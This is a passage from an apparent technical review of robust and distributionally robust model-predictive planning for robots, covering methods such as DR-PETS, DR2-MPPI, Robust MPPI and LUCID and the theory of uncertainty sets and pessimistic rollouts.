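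Jesawada and colleagues trained five networks for 100 episodes in the nominal environment and ran 50 simulations at each changed setting. The nominal pendulum weighed 1 kg, and the test masses ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 kg. The paper calls the difference between DR-PETS and PETS marginal, with slightly higher reward for DR-PETS above 1 kg. In the other task, a cart balances a pole whose nominal length is 0.5 metres. Both planners got much worse once the pole was longer than 0.6 metres, but DR-PETS declined more slowly up to the longest pole, 0.8 metres. The shaded bands in the plots show half of one standard error, roughly a quarter of the width of a 95% confidence interval, so the gap between curves that look well separated may still be noise. The paper doesn't give a value for $\epsilon$.

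### What "certifies" can mean

Jesawada and colleagues write that DR-PETS "certifies robustness against adversarial perturbations". A certificate would be a lower bound on the return that holds for every model in the ball. The linear approximation in step 2 does not provide one, because they do not bound its error. They instead assume that $\epsilon$ is small enough for the approximation to hold, which is common in this literature.

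The error can be large even when a plan suits the trained model perfectly. Suppose the return under an altered model is $J(v)=10-50v^2$, so any change to the trained model lowers the return. The gradient at $v=0$ is zero, so the penalty is zero for every $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the formula gives a worst-case return of 10, but the true worst case is 8. Even a correct bound would cover only models inside the ball, and the tests don't show that a pendulum 50% heavier than the nominal one lies there. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that DR-PETS prefers plans whose return is less sensitive to small errors in the model.

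A real bound needs a limit on how fast the outcome can change, known as a Lipschitz constant. *DR2-MPPI* (Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) has one because its uncertainty is about where moving obstacles will be. The robot's clearance changes by at most the error in an obstacle's predicted position, so an obstacle 10 centimetres from where the planner expected it changes the clearance by at most 10 centimetres. *DR2-MPPI* judges each planned state by its conditional value-at-risk, here the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, and proves that the worst case over a Wasserstein ball of radius $\epsilon$ adds at most $\epsilon/0.05=20\epsilon$ to this average.

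In practice this means a wider safety margin. In a simulated roundabout with vehicles 0.8 metres long, $\epsilon=0.094$ metres became a margin of 1.88 metres. Over 100 runs each, plain MPPI collided every time, DR2-MPPI with $\epsilon=0$ collided 67 times, and the full method never collided. An older risk-aware planner with the same margin also avoided every collision but did the task less well, with a cost of 9.95 against the full method's 7.29. The full method's mean planning time was 19.2 milliseconds, against 18.9 for plain MPPI. Beklaryan and colleagues chose the radius in preliminary runs and state that the experiments give no probabilistic guarantee of safety.

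The same device is much weaker for learned dynamics, because errors in a rollout can compound. If a model can amplify a deviation by up to 5% per step, a bound over 40 steps must allow for sevenfold growth. At 20% per step, the factor is almost 1,500, and a planner that relied on that bound would find no acceptable plan.

### Planning on the worst member of an ensemble

A much simpler kind of pessimism needs no gradients. *UMBRELLA* (Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues, 2021) plans for a self-driving car with an ensemble of models trained only on recorded traffic. Each sampled plan runs inside one member of the ensemble, and an MPPI average combines all the plans. The pessimistic variant, UMBRELLA-P, accounts for uncertainty about which member is right. It adds up the returns of the plans that ran in each member, then averages only the plans from the member with the lowest total.

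UMBRELLA-P picks one model before comparing plans, so it can miss the plan with the best worst case. Suppose model A predicts returns of 10 for braking and 0 for turning, while model B predicts 2 for braking and 7 for turning. UMBRELLA-P plans with B, which has the lower total (9 against 10), and therefore turns. Turning earns nothing if A is right, while braking earns at least 2 under either model.

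The driving results are mixed. In 30 simulated left turns across a busy junction, with starting positions like those in training, UMBRELLA succeeded in 63% and the pessimistic variant, UMBRELLA-P, in 50%. With unfamiliar starting positions, UMBRELLA fell to 43% while UMBRELLA-P reached 53%, a difference of three runs out of 30 that chance could easily produce. In a second test, the other cars replayed recorded motorway traffic and did not react to the planner's car. UMBRELLA-P changed lanes less often and succeeded in 53% of runs, against 60% for UMBRELLA. Diehl and colleagues suggest that the car was hit from behind because it stayed in its lane to avoid risk. Neither test changed the physics of the car. UMBRELLA-P adds negligible computation, but it discards every plan that ran in another ensemble member.

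### A nominal plan and a tracking controller

Engineers who build controllers for fast vehicles often assume that the model is roughly right but that outside disturbances are frequent. MPPI is especially vulnerable to such disturbances because it samples new plans around the previous one. If a skid leaves the car somewhere unexpected, the previous plan may be useless, and so may most of the new samples.

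Tube-MPPI adds an imaginary car that follows the model exactly and never skids. The planner samples rollouts around the imaginary car's plan, and a separate tracking controller steers the real car back towards it. *Robust Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Gandhi, Vlahov and colleagues, 2021) describes two faults in this method. The imaginary car's motion is computed without using the real car's position, so the two can drift apart. The sampled rollouts also leave out the tracking controller, so they predict movements the real car will not make. In one simulated failure, the real car slid off the track while the imaginary one drove straight on.

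Their remedy, Robust MPPI, includes the tracking controller in the rollouts and repositions the imaginary car at every step. It picks the candidate position closest to the real car whose free energy is below a threshold $\alpha$, usually the cost of a crash. The free energy of a state $x$ is

$$\mathcal F(x)=-\lambda\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-S/\lambda}\big],$$

where $S$ is the cost of a randomly sampled control sequence that starts from $x$, and $\lambda$ is the planner's temperature. The value is low if at least some of the sequences are cheap, and high if nearly everything the car might do ends badly.

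The guarantee limits how far the free energy can rise in one step, from the real state $x_0$ to the next state $x_1$:

$$\mathcal F(x_1)<\alpha+2E+\Big(L_\phi\rho^{T}+L_q\frac{1-\rho^{T}}{1-\rho}\Big)(m+d+D).$$

Here $m$ is the distance that the model moves the car in one step, $d$ is the gap between the real and the imaginary car, and $D$ is the largest possible disturbance. $L_q$ and $L_\phi$ are the steepest slopes of the running cost and the final cost, $T$ is the length of the plan, and $E$ is a limit on the sampling error. The proof derives the term $D$, but the published formula omits it. The bound requires the tracking controller to shrink the gap between the cars to at most a fraction $\rho<1$ of its previous size at each step, and the current imaginary state to have free energy below $\alpha$. It covers every disturbance up to $D$, so no adversary picks a worst case. However, it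 limits only how quickly the car's situation can worsen, and the car can still leave the track.

In small simulated systems, Gandhi and colleagues made the control noise far larger than the planner expected. With a tracking controller that provably shrinks the gap, the bound was tight enough to serve as a warning of approaching failure. With iLQG, a more common controller that relies on local linear approximations, the bound was so far above the observed values that they call it not very useful. The provable controller meets the theorem's condition but could not run in real time, so the car experiments used iLQG, which meets the condition at best in a small region.

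The car was AutoRally, a one-fifth-scale racer, with a neural network as its dynamics model. The network predicted the car's motion poorly in the simulator, so the simulated track was a fair test of planning with a wrong model. Each planner drove about 15 laps at the highest target speed it could handle without repeatedly rolling the car, which was 9 metres per second for Robust MPPI and 7 for MPPI and Tube-MPPI. Mean lap times were 29.1 seconds for Robust MPPI, 30.2 for MPPI and 30.5 for Tube-MPPI.

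On the physical car, all three planners had a target speed of 9 metres per second, and Robust MPPI lost its advantage in lap time, taking 31.1 seconds against 30.7 for plain MPPI. It drove slightly faster but took a longer line. It also had a different cost function from the other two, with a smaller penalty for sliding, so its more aggressive cornering may be due as much to that as to the planner. Most of the time the real car's own position served as the imaginary one, and all three planners behaved much alike, so the extra machinery makes a difference only after a large disturbance.

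### Caution that follows the prediction error

All the planners so far fix their level of caution in advance, but a robot can also check after every action whether its model was right. If the Hopper lands lower than predicted, the gap is evidence that something has changed. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, use a running average of this gap, the residual, to adjust MPPI while the robot runs. As the residual grows, the planner widens the margin around obstacles, raises the penalty for entering it and samples more cautious actions. It also raises the temperature, which here spreads the weight over more plans, because if the model is wrong, its ranking of the plans is unreliable and it makes less sense to rely on the top-ranked one. When the residual shrinks, the planner returns to nearly ordinary MPPI.

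The method needs no adversary and adds almost no computation, but the planner can respond to an error only after it occurs. With the averaging used in the experiments, the running average reflects about half of a sudden change after three steps and nine-tenths after ten.

Yoon and Kim derive a bound on the probability that a plan ends in an unsafe state. They assume that the dynamics can amplify errors only up to a limit, that sensor noise has a maximum, that random disturbances are rarely extreme, and that ordinary MPPI is competent when its model is accurate. They also assume that the mismatch does not grow during the plan, which is false when a robot is about to step from a dry floor onto a wet one. They conclude that the probability of a violation falls as the residual rises, but their proof does not show this. The bound is a product of two factors, and at a fixed distance from the obstacle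 one of them rises with the residual, so the conclusion holds only if the other falls faster.

The experiments do not test the theorem's margin either. With the first experiment's settings, the theorem requires a margin of more than 200 times the residual. The simulation used a margin equal to the residual, capped at one metre.

Even so, the simulated results are good. Yoon and Kim ran 50 trials per planner, with the same random seeds for both.

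| Simulated task | What the planner's model got wrong | Success, MPPI | Success, adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass steering round an obstacle | Actuators respond with a 0.9-second lag | 64% | 94% |
| Two-joint arm reaching past an obstacle | Link masses and a 0.15-second lag, with noisy sensors | 56% | 96% |

The point mass took slightly longer to reach its goal, 249 steps instead of 233. The arm reached its goal much sooner, in 26 steps instead of 101, and used less than half the control energy. But Yoon and Kim compared their planner only with MPPI at its default margin. A wider fixed margin might have done as well, as it nearly did in the roundabout. Both planners also used hand-written equations of motion, with errors present from the start. A learned world model could supply the same residual, but these tests do not show how well that would work.

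### Worst cases inside learned models

Among other recent methods that add disturbances to learned dynamics, LUCID, from *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026), comes closest to adversarial rollouts. It uses world models that predict in a latent space, where an arbitrary shift may not correspond to anything physical. LUCID therefore limits the adversary to predictions that are close to the model's own, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and that a separate detector accepts as familiar. It penalizes the adversary for making a rollout stray too far, whereas Herremans and colleagues end the rollout.

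LUCID also sets its limits by calibration instead of by hand. Seo and Bajcsy run the model on held-out trajectories and choose limits that cover nearly all of its prediction errors, 99% of the trajectories in one test. This coverage carries over to deployment only if the new trajectories resemble the held-out ones. The calibration therefore protects against rare outcomes under familiar conditions, but not against a change of physics that the held-out trajectories never included, such as a new torso mass.

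LUCID trains an adversary network, a safety value function and a fallback policy beforehand, without changing the task policy. At run time, it either overrides the task policy's unsafe actions or picks the best of several proposals under the adversary's predictions. In trials with a simulated car whose steering sometimes reversed, the failure rate was 11.4% with the ordinary world model, 6.1% when the planner took the worst of ten sampled predictions, and 3.8% with LUCID.

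Other planners compute every outcome that a bounded disturbance could cause, rather than searching for the worst one. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) does this with learned dynamics at about 10 plans per second. It outperformed ordinary planning mainly under large disturbances, especially with a simulated quadrotor. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) pairs a planner with an adaptive controller that limits how far the real system can stray, and uses this limit to set the radius of the Wasserstein ball.

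The search for a worst case becomes easier if the disturbance acts through the same channels as the robot's motors. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) shows that, to first order, planning against the worst disturbance then reduces to ordinary planning with weaker motors. A robot that can push with force 10 against a disturbance of at most 3 plans as if it had 7. MPPI can solve that problem directly. This simplification does not apply to the Hopper, because its three motors cannot cancel an arbitrary push on a body that moves in six independent ways.

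A planner can also apply caution to the value it assigns to the end of a plan. Li and Lee (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control*, estimate the future cost with a Gaussian process, a regression method that gives a spread with every estimate. They add $\kappa$ times that spread to the cost, so plans that end in unfamiliar states look worse. In a simulated chemical reactor, the squared error averaged over five seeds was 80.5% lower than with a planner that had no terminal value. That reduction combines the benefit of caution with the benefit of accounting for costs beyond the end of the plan.

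*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) uses an adversary only during training, not during planning. The method alters states and actions to increase the world model's prediction error, then trains the model on the altered examples. This smooths the planning problem, but it requires retraining the world model and adds no pessimism to the plans.

### The methods side by side

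The guarantees in the table hold only under the assumptions described above. "Adversarial rollouts" refers to the method of Herremans and colleagues.

| Planner | What may be wrong | How it handles the worst case | Extra work while planning | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial rollouts | Each predicted next state | Gradient search against the nominal value function | One to three gradient steps per predicted state | None for rollouts longer than one step |
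| DR-PETS | Each network in the ensemble | First-order formula | A gradient of the return per network and plan | None without a limit on the approximation error |
| DR2-MPPI | Future positions of obstacles | Lipschitz bound, equivalent to a wider margin | Almost none | Bound on collision risk if the true distribution lies in the ball |
| UMBRELLA-P | Which ensemble member is right | Plans with the member that has the lowest total return | Almost none, but it discards most plans | None |
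| Tube-MPPI | Disturbances from outside | Tracking controller follows an undisturbed plan | A second simulated system | None |
| Robust MPPI | Bounded disturbances from outside | Tracking controller, also included in the rollouts | Extra rollouts to place the nominal state | Limit on the rise of free energy in one step |
| Residual-Conservative MPPI | The model, judged by its recent errors | No search; margins grow with the error | Almost none | Bound on the risk of an unsafe final state, if the mismatch does not grow |
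| LUCID | Each predicted latent state | Network trained as an adversary | A pass through that network per prediction | Coverage of prediction errors in conditions like those of the calibration data |
| Li and Lee's planner | The value at the end of the plan | No search; a penalty on uncertain values | One estimate of the spread per plan | None for changed physics |

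## Theory of the uncertainty set

A worst-case planner protects a robot only against the transition models in its uncertainty set. If the set leaves out heavier torsos, for example, the planner offers no guarantee for them. Including bodies that could never exist lowers the robot's performance without protecting it against any real change. The set usually contains every model within some distance of the nominal one, so choosing the set is mostly a matter of choosing how to measure that distance.

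### Changing the probabilities of outcomes

An older choice of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each state and action, the set contains every transition $P$ with

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,\bar P)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\left[\log\frac{P(s')}{\bar P(s')}\right]\le\epsilon .$$

Suppose that under the nominal model a robot has a 99% chance of landing upright and a 1% chance of falling. A budget of $\epsilon=0.05$ lets the adversary raise the chance of a fall to about 5.5%. In general, the worst model multiplies the probability of each outcome by $e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to one, where $\lambda$ is set so that the adversary uses the whole budget.

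Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, used such bounds for problems with finitely many states and actions, and found that robustness added almost no computation. The set suits problems with counts of how often each outcome followed each action.

A KL-divergence uncertainty set suits a simulated robot badly because the adversary can only reweight outcomes that already have some probability under the nominal model $\bar P$. If $P$ assigns any probability to a state that has zero probability under $\bar P$, the fraction inside the logarithm divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. In a simulator without noise, the current state and action determine the next state exactly. A slightly heavier torso leads to a slightly different next state, so the divergence between the heavier robot's dynamics and the nominal dynamics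 is infinite.

Adding a little noise makes the divergence finite but hardly more useful. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $m$ apart, the divergence is $m^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The same physical shift of 0.016 therefore has a divergence of 0.5 if $\sigma$ is 0.016, 50 if it is 0.0016, and 5,000 if it is 0.00016. A budget of $\epsilon$ lets the adversary move the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. The world models in MBPO predict normal distributions, but a network that has learned a noise-free simulator well predicts very narrow ones, so an adversary limited by Kullback-Leibler divergence could barely move the robot.

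### Moving the outcomes themselves

Optimal transport cost measures how far the outcomes move. The designer picks a function $d(\bar s',s')$ for the cost of moving a nominal next state $\bar s'$ to another state $s'$. It must never be negative, and leaving a state where it is must cost nothing. The cost between two transition models is then the average cost under the cheapest plan for turning one into the other:

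$$\mathrm{OTC}_d(\bar P,P)=\inf_{\nu\in\Gamma(\bar P,P)}\mathbb E_{(\bar s',s')\sim\nu}\big[d(\bar s',s')\big].$$

Here $\Gamma(\bar P,P)$ is the set of couplings, which are joint distributions of $\bar s'$ and $s'$ with marginals $\bar P$ and $P$. A coupling specifies how much probability moves from each $\bar s'$ to each $s'$. The uncertainty set contains every $P$ whose transport cost from $\bar P$ is at most $\epsilon$.

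If $d$ is ordinary distance, a shift of 0.016 has a transport cost of 0.016 whether the predictions are broad, narrow or exact. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) built its set this way to train robust policies, and Herremans and colleagues used the same construction for planning. The cost $d$ need not be a true distance. For example, setting $d$ to 1 for any move and 0 for none gives total variation, another standard measure of the difference between distributions.

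### From a search over models to a search over shifts

The set would be of little use if the planner had to search through all the distributions in it. Theorem 1 of Queeney and colleagues replaces that search with one over shifts of individual next states:

$$\inf_{P:\,\mathrm{OTC}_d(\bar P,P)\le\epsilon}\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\big[V(s')\big]=\min_{g}\;\mathbb E_{\bar s'\sim\bar P}\big[V(g(\bar s'))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_{\bar s'\sim\bar P}\big[d(\bar s',g(\bar s'))\big]\le\epsilon .$$

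The function $g$ maps each nominal next state to a worse one. An algorithm can therefore sample next states from the nominal model, or reuse recorded ones, and apply $g$ to them without having to construct a new transition model.

The theorem has two stated assumptions. The first is that $V$ is lower semicontinuous and its absolute value has a finite average under the nominal model. Lower semicontinuity rules out points where the value jumps above that of all nearby states, and neural networks satisfy it because they are continuous. The second assumption is that a worst-case transport plan exists, which holds if the possible next states form a closed and bounded region.

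The proof puts a price on movement. A duality theorem by Blanchet and Murthy turns the left-hand side into

$$\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\mathbb E_{\bar s'\sim\bar P}\Big[\inf_{s'}\big(V(s')+\lambda\,d(\bar s',s')\big)\Big]-\lambda\epsilon\Big\}.$$

With the multiplier $\lambda$ fixed, each nominal next state has its own small problem, which is to find the state that best trades off low value against the penalty for moving there. The right-hand side of the theorem leads to the same expression, since $g$ can also treat every next state separately. It remains to show that some allowed $g$ attains the worst case. Queeney and colleagues take the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$, let $g$ send each next state to the solution of its small problem, and argue that these shifts use exactly the budget whenever $\lambda^*$ is above zero. This $g$ is then allowed and attains the worst case.

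That last step needs a condition the paper does not list. Suppose the nominal model predicts exactly 0, and the value of a state $x$ between 0 and 1 is $-x^2$. If the adversary may move probability by an average distance of at most 0.5, it can send half to 1 and leave half at 0, for an expected value of $-0.5$. A function $g$ has to move all the probability to the same state, which can be no further than 0.5, where the value is only $-0.25$. At the optimal multiplier, $\lambda^*=1$, the states 0 and 1 are equally good for the adversary, but choosing either one gives a distance of 0 or 1, not 0.5.

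The theorem holds if the nominal prediction spreads its probability smoothly, as a bell curve does, because $g$ can then shift some of the next states one way and the rest another. It can fail when the dynamics are exactly deterministic, as they are in Queeney and colleagues' test tasks. In that case, a single shift per transition can miss part of the worst case the set allows, so a guarantee for the full set would be too optimistic.

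### An average budget and a fixed ball

Herremans and colleagues measure each shift by straight-line distance and limit it to $r$. The average shift is then also at most $r$, so every distribution this adversary can produce lies in the optimal transport set defined by the same distance with $\epsilon=r$. That set also contains distributions the adversary can't produce, because a limit on the average allows some outcomes to shift by more than $r$ if others shift by less.

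Suppose two next states are equally likely, and the value falls by 5 per unit of distance from the first and by 1 per unit from the second. An adversary confined to a ball of radius 0.06 around each state can lower the values by 0.3 and 0.06, an average of 0.18. If only the average shift is limited to 0.06, the adversary would move the first state by 0.12 and keep the second in place, which lowers the average value by 0.3.

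The difference affects which physical changes the guarantee covers. The ball describes steady small errors better than rare large ones. For example, if the Hopper's foot slips with probability 2%, and a slip changes its forward speed by 1 metre per second, the average shift is 0.02. That is within an average budget of 0.06, but the slip itself lies far outside the ball.

In exchange, the ball is simpler. The worst case over all models that move no outcome further than $r$ is just the average of the worst values in the balls, with no price to find and no trouble with ties:

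$$\mathbb E_{\bar s'\sim\bar P}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le r}V(\bar s'+\delta)\Big].$$

A planner can compute this separately for each prediction. In practice, Queeney and colleagues instead averaged the budget over all recorded transitions, so their adversary can use less of it on some states and more on others.

### Rectangularity

The sets so far concern one state and one action. To build a set for the whole environment, nearly all of this work takes every combination of the separate sets:

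$$\mathcal P=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal P_{s,a}.$$

This formula expresses rectangularity. The property is named after the rectangle, in which the choice of horizontal position does not limit the vertical position.

With this property, the worst-case problem becomes a recursion much like the ordinary one:

$$V(s)=\max_a\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\;\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

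If the right-hand side is applied repeatedly to any initial guess for $V$, each application multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002; journal version 2005) proved that the main results of dynamic programming carry over to rectangular uncertainty sets. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) also used rectangular sets, motivated by the observation that optimal policies can be very sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities.

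Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, built the set from recorded data so that it contains the true transition with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The policy then earns at least its worst-case return with at least that probability. A radius tuned by hand, like that of Herremans and colleagues, gives no such guarantee. The 2013 paper also named a weaker property, s-rectangularity, which keeps the adversary's choices at different states independent but may link its choices for different actions in the same state. According to the review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), this amounts to an adversary that must choose before it sees the agent's action. Under full rectangularity, the adversary can choose after seeing the action.

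The recursion needs rectangularity because it minimizes at each state and action separately, and its result is the worst case of the original problem only if one model in the set achieves all those minima together. Grand-Clément proves that the recursion gives the right answer for every reward function, starting point and discount factor only if the set is rectangular after all mixtures of its members are added. Without rectangularity, even approximating the worst case is NP-hard, according to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026). *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) attributes this difficulty to the lack of a recursion that converges in this way. More precisely, Grand-Clément shows that the recursion still converges, but to the worst case of the smallest rectangular set that contains the original.

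That larger set can give a much more pessimistic guarantee. In the earlier example of a choice between two actions, where only one leads to the reward, an agent could guarantee an expected return of about 4.29 by trying one action and remembering the result. This works because the adversary picks one model for the whole run. If the adversary can choose again on every visit, before it sees the action, remembering the result doesn't help, and the best guarantee drops to 2.37, which the agent gets by tossing a coin each time. If the adversary can choose after it sees the action, it can always make that action the wrong one, and the guarantee is zero.

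Treating states as independent can also lower the reward an agent can guarantee. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and acts once. A single unknown number $p$ between 0 and 1 affects both states. In one state, the better action gives an average reward of $1-p$. In the other, the agent can take nothing or accept a gamble with an average reward of $2p-1$. A rectangular adversary can set $p=1$ in the first state and $p=0$ in the second, so the agent can guarantee only zero. If $p$ must be the same in both, an agent that accepts the gamble with probability 1/2 gets an average reward of 0.25 for every $p$, because any change in $p$ raises the average reward in one state by as much as it lowers it in the other.

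The mass of a Hopper's torso is a number of this kind. A heavier Hopper is heavier at every step, so its errors follow a pattern in which the same torque always accelerates it less. The smallest rectangular set that contains every torso between 3 and 4 kilograms also contains one that weighs 4 kilograms as the leg pushes off and 3 kilograms whenever extra weight would have steadied the robot. The balls used by Herremans and colleagues allow even more, because their adversary can tip the torso forwards at one step and slow the leg at the next, which no single change of mass could do.

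If the true robot is in the set, the guarantee still holds, but it is lower than it needs to be. Grand-Clément shows that, when the set is rectangular and the policy depends only on the current state, an adversary that may change the transition at every step can do no more harm than one that picks a single model at the start. The guarantee therefore also covers physics that change during a run, such as when a load slides about on the robot's back.

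Some sets, such as r-rectangular ones, lie in between. In an r-rectangular set, every transition is a mixture of a limited number of shared factors, and the adversary chooses each factor once for all states and actions. This represents a change of mass more realistically, but requires finding suitable factors. Full rectangularity is the obvious choice for a planner that perturbs one predicted state after another, because any link between steps would force it to search over whole rollouts.

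### Which physical changes fit inside the ball

A radius of 0.06 is hard to interpret on its own. Consider a mass that slides along a frictionless track. The world model has learned that it weighs 1 kilogram, but it really weighs 1.25. A force $F$ acting for one control step $\Delta t$ changes its speed by $F\Delta t/m$, so after one step the prediction is wrong by

$$F\,\Delta t\left(\frac{1}{1}-\frac{1}{1.25}\right)=0.2\,F\,\Delta t .$$

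The Hopper's control step is 0.008 seconds. With a force of 10 newtons, the model predicts a gain of 0.08 metres per second and the mass gains 0.064. The error of 0.016 is well inside a ball of radius 0.06. With 50 newtons, the model predicts 0.4, the mass gains 0.32, and the error of 0.08 is outside. The limit is at 37.5 newtons. (The error in position is at most about 0.0006 metres in either case, too small to matter here.)

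Whether the uncertainty set includes a 25% heavier body depends on how hard the robot pushes. The worst-case guarantee requires the true transition to lie inside the ball at every state and action. A hopping robot meets its largest forces when its foot strikes the ground, so a set that covers the heavier body in gentle motion may not cover it during these impacts, when the robot is most likely to fall.

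The ball is centred on the learned prediction, so it must also cover the world model's errors. If the model already misjudges the speed by 0.05, only 0.01 is guaranteed to remain for a change of mass, and a push of 10 newtons could exceed that. A planner with a poor model therefore needs a larger radius to cover the same physical change.

### Units and the shape of the set

The perturbations that a plain L2 ball allows depend on the choice of units. If the Hopper's angles were measured in degrees instead of radians and the radius stayed at 0.06, the adversary could change those angles by only about 1/57 as much, even though the robot itself would be the same.

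The sliding mass shows why this matters even in consistent units. In one step, a wrong mass disturbs the speed at least 125 times as much as the position. A round ball allows equal errors in both, so if position errors do more damage, the adversary can use its whole budget on a jump in position that no force of ordinary size could cause. The theory does not require a round ball, because $d$ can weight each dimension differently. An engineer who knows the plausible range of masses could estimate the one-step error in each dimension and stretch the ball to match.

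Queeney and colleagues measure the change in each dimension as a percentage of the movement that the nominal model predicts. For a state with $n$ dimensions, their cost is

$$d(\bar s',s')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{s'_i-s_i}{\bar s'_i-s_i}-1\right)^2 .$$

Units cancel in the fraction. In the sliding-mass example, the heavier mass gains 80% of the predicted speed under any force, so the squared fraction for that dimension is always $0.2^2=0.04$, at 10 newtons and at 50. A single budget can cover a given change of mass whatever the force. The budget in the experiments was much smaller than this example needs, at about 2% per dimension on average.

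A percentage is a poor measure of error when the predicted movement is close to zero. Suppose a vertical force of 10 newtons holds up the 1-kilogram mass, which weighs 9.81 newtons. The model predicts an upward acceleration of 0.19 metres per second squared, but the 1.25-kilogram mass accelerates downwards at 1.81 metres per second squared. The absolute error in speed after one step is still 0.016 metres per second, but the percentage error exceeds 1,000%. If the model predicts no movement at all in some dimension, no finite percentage budget lets the adversary change the prediction in that dimension. Robots spend much of their time balancing forces against gravity, so predictions close to zero are not rare.

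Recent work also lets the size of the set vary from state to state, but for falsified observations rather than changed physics. In *Beyond $L_{\infty}$-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) added a constant error to one of the Hopper's eleven readings at a time. An error of 0.4 in the torso's angular velocity cut the trained policy's score from about 3,548 to 415. The same error in the height cut it to 1,094, but in the torso angle it made no noticeable difference. They then compute a separate limit for each reading in each state, seeking the largest limits that keep the loss of return within a chosen tolerance. Readings to which the policy is more sensitive therefore generally get smaller limits. The formula relies on approximations and ignores correlations between the readings.

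Their numbers do not apply to an adversary that changes the dynamics. A false torso angle reading of 0.4 radians barely affects the policy, but a real tilt of 0.4 radians is twice the tilt that ends the episode. Chen and colleagues cite other work that shapes uncertainty sets for transitions, including Petrik and Russel (2019), which uses the value function.

A planner could not simply use a fixed tolerance. If the designer shrank the uncertainty ball wherever the value function is steep, so that every state lost the same amount of value, the adversary would no longer affect the choice between plans of the same length.

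## Theory of pessimistic rollouts

To find the worst transition, an adversary has to rank the states it could bring about. It should rank them by the robust value function, which gives the policy's return if the adversary keeps choosing the worst transitions. The adversary of Herremans and colleagues has only the nominal value function, which assumes normal physics from the next state onwards, so it chooses each shift without accounting for the shifts it will make later.

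### The robust Bellman operator

For a fixed policy $\pi$, the robust Bellman operator turns one estimate of the value function into another:

$$(\mathcal T^{\pi}_{\mathcal P}V)(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\big[V(s')\big]\Big].$$

This is the recursion for rectangular sets, but with the policy's own actions in place of the best ones. *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that, like that recursion, it converges from any starting estimate, in this case to the policy's robust value function. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves that it is also monotone, meaning that raising the input estimate never lowers the output estimate.

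Convergence can be slow. With a discount factor of 0.99, 40 applications may leave 67% of the initial error, and reducing it to 1% may take 459. Even with a perfect adversary and 40-step rollouts, a planner's estimate could therefore be far from the robust value.

### Depth one and greater depths

A rollout of depth one adds the first reward to the nominal value of the worst next state. For actions drawn from the trained policy, this is the same as applying the robust Bellman operator once to the nominal value function. Herremans and colleagues note this relation and add that it does not strictly hold at other depths.

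Depth two shows where the link breaks. Applying the operator twice requires the adversary to choose the first transition by looking at values that already include its second move:

$$r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\min_{P}\mathbb E_{s_1\sim P}\big[(\mathcal T^{\pi}_{\mathcal P}V^{\pi})(s_1)\big].$$

In the two-step rollout, the adversary chooses the first transition to minimize $V^{\pi}(s_1)$, which doesn't account for the adversary's second move. Its second choice is correct because only the nominal value follows it. In a rollout of any depth, the adversary minimizes the right quantity only at the last step.

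### An ordering of the estimates

Herremans and colleagues give no formal guarantee for deeper rollouts, but the properties above imply a limited one. The derivation, which is not from their paper, assumes a fixed policy, an exact world model and value function, an adversary that finds the exact minimum, and an uncertainty set that contains the nominal dynamics.

The adversary always minimizes the same function, so its choice at a given state and action does not depend on how many steps remain. Its choices therefore define a single transition model, $P_1$. Let $W_N$ be the estimate from a rollout of depth $N$, where $W_0$ is the nominal value.

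1. The adversary could have left the nominal dynamics alone, so its choice can only lower the nominal value. This gives $W_1\le W_0$.
2. Adding a step to a rollout means applying the Bellman operator for $P_1$ once more. That operator is also monotone, so $W_1\le W_0$ implies $W_2\le W_1$, and so on for every depth.
3. As the rollout grows, discounting shrinks the weight of the nominal value at its end. The estimates approach $v^{\pi,P_1}$, the policy's true value under $P_1$.
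4. $P_1$ belongs to the uncertainty set, and the robust value $v^{\pi}_{\mathcal P}$ is the lowest value that any model in the set can produce.

Together these steps give

$$v^{\pi,\bar P}\;\ge\;W_1\;\ge\;W_2\;\ge\;\cdots\;\ge\;v^{\pi,P_1}\;\ge\;v^{\pi}_{\mathcal P}.$$

Deeper rollouts make the value estimate more pessimistic, bringing it closer to the robust value, which is the policy's value in the true worst case. The estimate never falls below the robust value, but it may converge to a value well above it, $v^{\pi,P_1}$.

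Some errors invalidate the ordering but not the lower limit. If the gradient search misses the minimum, the shift it finds still lies inside the ball, so the estimate cannot fall below the robust value. The limit also holds if the value network overestimates, but an underestimate or an error in the world model can push the estimate below the robust value.

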